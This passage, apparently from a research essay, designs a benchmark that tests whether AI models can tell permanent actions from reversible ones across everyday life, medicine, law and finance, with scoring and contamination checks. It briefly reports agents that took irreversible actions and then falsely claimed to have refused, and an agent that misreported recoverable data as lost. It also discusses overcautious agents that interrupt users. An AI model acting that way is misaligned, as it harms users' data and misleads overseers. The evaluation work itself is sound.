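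In one of these experiments, an agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, which meets the definition of restoration, but it also deleted the colleague's row. A test question should therefore ask whether anyone can undo the action without losing later work. Otherwise, the test will count this deletion as a successful undo.

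Trying to undo an action also gives stronger evidence of reversibility than of permanence. One success shows that the action was reversible under those conditions, but a failure shows only that one method failed. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, an empty text box doesn't prove that the text can't be recovered by any means. The question therefore has to list the available means, and the researchers have to try each of them.

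The second method is to compute the answer in a formal planning domain, a small world in which every fact and action is written down. Faber and colleagues wrote programs that search for an undo sequence of a chosen length. If the search finds nothing, a longer sequence might still work, but in a small enough world a computer can check every state. Fifteen yes-or-no facts allow at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ states. If no route leads from the state after the action back to the state before it, the action is irreversible in that world, and the label doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Canonaco and colleagues had to leave many actions unclassified, partly because they asked whether one undo sequence works from every state. That is harder to determine than what a test question needs, which is whether the action can be undone from one particular state.

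The computed answer is correct for the small world but may not hold in the real one. For example, if the designer forgets to include the bin that deleted files go to, the computer will prove that deleting a file is permanent.

Rules with dates provide a third kind of answer key, suited to law, finance and some of medicine. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) contains 142 questions about Australian medical rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidised drug. Each answer is stored with its source, the sentence that supports it and the date the rule took effect. A program checks that the sentence is still in the source.

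One answer in the key was out of date anyway. The question was how long, at minimum, a teenager needs preventive antibiotics after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the guideline cut the minimum from ten years to five in 2020. Of 28 models, 19 were marked wrong for giving the current rule, and 8 were marked right for giving the old one. A test of whether rights have expired would often run into this problem. Half of the 156,650 Thai court decisions audited for *NitiBench+* (2026) cite law that has since changed. *norregel* (2026), a test of figures in Norwegian law, reduces the problem by comparing each answer with the figure's full history, which separates outdated answers from those that were never right. The same method would catch the outdated answer that American savers can reverse a Roth conversion.

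The fourth method is to ask experts, and for most medical questions it is the only one. Experts can agree closely when the question is clear. Wu and colleagues report that in NOHARM, the three physicians' ratings fell within two points of each other on the nine-point scale for 95.5 per cent of the actions judged appropriate or inappropriate, though the physicians were rating whether actions were appropriate, not whether their consequences were permanent.

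Agreement on reversibility itself has been poor, both among the people who labelled phone actions and in Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own register, where only about half of the ratings matched. The reviewer gave the same rating for 58 of the 68 tools in the register's two extreme classes, "no effect" and "irreversible", but for only 17 of the 80 tools in the three classes between them. He agreed about only one of the 31 tools listed as fully restorable. This thin evidence suggests that people can recognise the clear cases but need to be told much more about the others.

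Experts may be more useful for checking questions than for supplying answers. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a model write 697 questions about changes in German law, and legal experts accepted 312 of them. In some of the rejected questions, the change in the law made no difference to the outcome, a flaw that would also ruin a question about permanence.

For most purposes, the best way to establish whether an action can be undone is to try undoing it, if that is safe. If it isn't, the next best is to check a current rule, or to ask experts if no such rule exists. For invented worlds, the answer can be computed.

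### Keeping the questions new

The simplest way to keep questions new is not to publish them. Wu and colleagues released 30 per cent of the NOHARM cases and kept the rest private. To see how prior exposure to the cases would affect scores, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases and recommended answers in its prompt, and they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on the same cases. Both became nearly perfect on the public cases but did clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed such a gap.

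This is good evidence that none of the models had memorised the public cases, but it would not reveal a leak that helped equally with both sets. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a set of puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing the halves would not have revealed the training. *CleanScore* (2026) raises a similar problem with comparing a model's results on a question's public wording and on independently written versions of it. If the model does equally well on both, the public wording probably isn't helping it much, but the model may still have learned the content.

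Using private questions also makes them less private, because the model's provider receives them. Wu and colleagues asked the providers of the clinical tools not to keep any data. During a pilot for *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tested models on made-up language rules, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of at least one rule weeks later.

A test has no fixed list of questions to leak if a program generates new ones from a random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. *RELIC* (2025) creates random grammars and tests whether a model can tell if a string of symbols obeys them. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a permanence test. It generates bankruptcy cases from real statutes and calculates the correct answers, so anyone can produce new cases on demand. A generator for permanence could vary the date of a purchase, the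 length of the return period and the day the customer changes her mind.

Such questions are new, but their pattern may be familiar. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares models' scores on 89 coding tasks before and after slight changes to the requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 per cent of the original tasks and 68.0 per cent of the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 and 62.5 per cent. The changes may have made some tasks harder, but part of the drop probably comes from the models' familiarity with the originals. A permanence test could use the same check by altering details that should not affect the answer and reporting scores on both versions.

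Researchers can go further and invent the rules. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, includes five fictional systems of regulation. A permanence test might describe a country where a sale becomes final at the second new moon after payment. No model can have read about that law, but the test's designer should still search public collections of training text for anything similar, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* did.

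Real rules that changed after a model's training data ended are also new to it. Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about such rules. In one, set in February 2025, a German tenant emails her objection to the termination of her lease. Email became valid for such objections on 1 January 2025; before then, she would have needed a signed letter. Without a search system, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 per cent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 per cent. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well or better. When a search system supplied the version of the law in force on the relevant date, both models got between 83 and 87 per cent right.

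These questions soon stop being useful, because the next model will have been trained on the new law. They also test two things: whether the model has learned that the rule changed, and whether it can work out what the rule means for the person asking. Either failure could lead a tenant to believe wrongly that her objection was invalid, and she may lose her home as a result, but the two failures need different remedies. A model that hasn't learned the rule needs a better source, while one that misapplies the rule would get the answer wrong even if it were given the text.

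### Pairs that differ only in the means of recovery

Suppose an agent deletes a folder on 3 March. The company's storage service keeps deleted folders for 30 days, and there is no other copy. If a manager asks on 20 March for the folder back, 17 days after the deletion, the service can restore it. If she asks on 20 April, after 48 days, nobody can. The two questions differ only in the month but have opposite answers.

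Paired items like these prevent a model from succeeding by spotting the word "delete" or by judging how bad it would be to lose the folder, because the word and the folder are the same in both versions. If the permanent version said "the backup has expired" and the reversible one said "the backup is working", a model could still learn to look for the word "expired". Changing only a date avoids this, as does mentioning an expired backup in both versions but making it the backup of a different folder in one of them. The model should also receive the two versions in separate conversations, since seeing them together would reveal which detail matters.

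Several recent tests of agents use pairs of similar cases. *SameFact* (2026) has 300 pairs, each with the same task and proposed action but one changed fact relevant to safety, such as whether the agent has authorisation. The researchers measured judgement and action separately, and found that how much a fact mattered depended on the model, the fact and the way they asked. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a model rewrites the situation around an agent so that safe behaviour becomes unsafe, or the reverse, while every action stays word for word the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with nearly identical ones that it should leave alone. Some agents took an irreversible action on tasks they should have left alone, then claimed to have refused. FinalityBench's twin orders are also pairs, but the agent can't tell them apart until the payment settles or fails.

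To score a pair, let $p_1$ be the model's stated probability of permanence for the permanent case and $p_0$ its probability for the reversible one. The Brier score for the pair is

$$\frac{(1 - p_1)^2 + p_0^2}{2}.$$

A model that ignores the difference gives the same probability $p$ to both, and its score becomes

$$\frac{(1 - p)^2 + p^2}{2} = 0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2.$$

This is never below 0.25, the score for answering 50 per cent to both. A model can do better than 0.25 only by giving the permanent case the higher probability.

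| Answers (permanent case, reversible case) | Underestimation, $(1 - p_1)^2$ | Overestimation, $p_0^2$ | Brier score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10%, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 95%, 85% | 0.0025 | 0.7225 | 0.3625 |
| 90%, 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

The first and third models have the same Brier score, but their errors would cause different problems. An agent that calls everything permanent will keep interrupting its user or, like Replit's agent, say that recoverable data is gone, while one that calls everything reversible may delete the only copy of an archive. Researchers should therefore report underestimation and overestimation separately.

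A model that gives the permanent case a 95 per cent chance of being permanent and the reversible case 85 per cent has ranked the two correctly, but the second figure is so far off that the model scores worse than one that answers 50 per cent to both. The results should also report the share of pairs in which the permanent case gets the higher probability, since that measure would credit the correct ranking.

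### Reading or common sense?

One objection to using invented worlds is that the model only has to follow a stated rule. Suppose a tester tells a model that broken glass becomes whole again when someone buries it within three days, and then asks about a vase that broke yesterday. The model can answer without any knowledge of glass. In ordinary life nobody states the rule. Recipes don't include a reminder that an egg can't be uncooked, and a model that depends on being told will fail where people would expect common sense.

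This is a sound objection to a test made up only of invented worlds. A test can meet it by asking each question about the real world twice, once with the relevant rule and once without it, as Epstein did. On the questions that suited this comparison, his 28 models failed at least one version 791 times. In 684 cases the model was wrong without the rule and right with it, in 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right only without the rule. So the models could mostly apply the rules but often hadn't learned them, which a single score would not have shown.

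The same method works for everyday questions. A model could first say whether a week-old acrylic paint stain will wash out of a shirt, then answer again after reading that acrylic paint doesn't dissolve in water once dry. If it fails only the first time, it lacked that fact, but if it fails both times, it can't draw the right conclusion even when it has the fact.

Reading a rule is not always easy, either. One of Epstein's questions depended on a clause containing the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Although the models were given the clause, 13 of the 28 answered that no exception applied. Such exceptions often decide whether a late claim can still be accepted or a closed case reopened, so a model that overlooks them will call some reversible outcomes permanent. Agents also spend much of their time working from documentation for tools they have never used, which is similar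 to learning the rules of an invented world. The test should therefore include the invented questions but score them separately.

### A test plan

A reasonable test would have 500 pairs, 125 each from everyday life, medicine, law and finance. The researchers would publish 100 pairs so that others could examine the method, and keep the other 400 private. Every question would name the person who wants to undo the action, the means available and the time.

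| Area | Action in both cases | Reversible case | Permanent case | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Spilling acrylic paint on a cotton shirt | The owner rinses it after two minutes | The owner rinses it after a week | Ten trials of each |
| Medicine | Pulling out the wrong adult tooth | The tooth is in saline ten minutes later | The clinic incinerated the tooth last week | Three dentists |
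| Law | Buying a flat in China from a seller who lied | The buyer discovered the lie 11 months ago | She discovered it 13 months ago | The statute in force, which gives her a year to cancel |
| Finance | Wiring money abroad from the United States | The sender asks to cancel after 20 minutes, before the money arrives | She asks after 50 minutes, when her right to cancel has ended | The federal regulation |

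The answers won't always be a simple yes or no. If water removes the fresh paint in nine trials out of ten, the researchers can score the model against each trial, and the best estimate of the chance that the stain is permanent is then 10 per cent rather than zero. The dentists would have to decide how well a replanted tooth must heal before it counts as restored.

Severity is the same within each pair because both items involve the same shirt, tooth, flat or sum of money, but it should range from trivial to grave across pairs. If a model overestimates permanence mainly when the stakes are high, its answers probably still depend partly on how bad the outcome sounds.

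People should take the test too. For each question, five people who did not help write it would read the same text as the models and give a probability. Members of the public would answer the everyday questions, and clinicians, lawyers and bank staff would answer the others. Each person would see only one version of a pair. Epstein had no such baseline, so we cannot tell whether the models' 56 per cent on drug subsidies was better or worse than doctors' performance. The human answers would also help identify badly written questions. Where most of the experts disagree with the answer key, the researchers should check the question before they see any model's answers, to avoid keeping questions that favour a model they prefer.

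These steps require drafting more pairs than end up in the test. Prior and colleagues kept 45 per cent of their drafts, and at that rate a test of 500 pairs would need about 1,100 drafts.

For the sample size, suppose a pair counts as correct if the model gives the permanent case more than 50 per cent and the reversible case less. A model that gives both cases the same answer gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter. If a model gets 80 per cent of the 400 private pairs right, the 95 per cent margin of error is

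$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039,$$

or about 4 percentage points either way. For a single area, with 100 private pairs, it is about 8 points. That is enough to tell a good model from a poor one in each area, but not to rank several good ones. The private share can't be much smaller, since a score based on fewer questions is noisier, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes. Comparing the 100 public pairs with the 400 private ones would reveal memorisation only if the gap was larger than about 9 points.

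A high pass mark requires even more questions. The best model in Epstein's test scored 92.7 per cent, and he calculated that he would need about 350 questions, instead of 142, to establish that such a model falls short of 95 per cent. Four hundred pairs would be just about enough.

It would be tempting to write 40 situations and produce ten versions of each, but answers to versions of the same case tend to be right or wrong together. In NOHARM, which has 11 versions of each case, Wu and colleagues report a correlation within cases of between 0.5 and 0.85. With $n$ items, $m$ versions per case and a correlation of $\rho$, the number of unrelated items that would give the same precision is

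$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

For NOHARM's 1,100 items, that comes to between 116 and 183. Wu and colleagues accounted for this in their margins of error. In a permanence test, each pair should have its own situation, and new versions generated from a random seed should replace old ones rather than add to the count.
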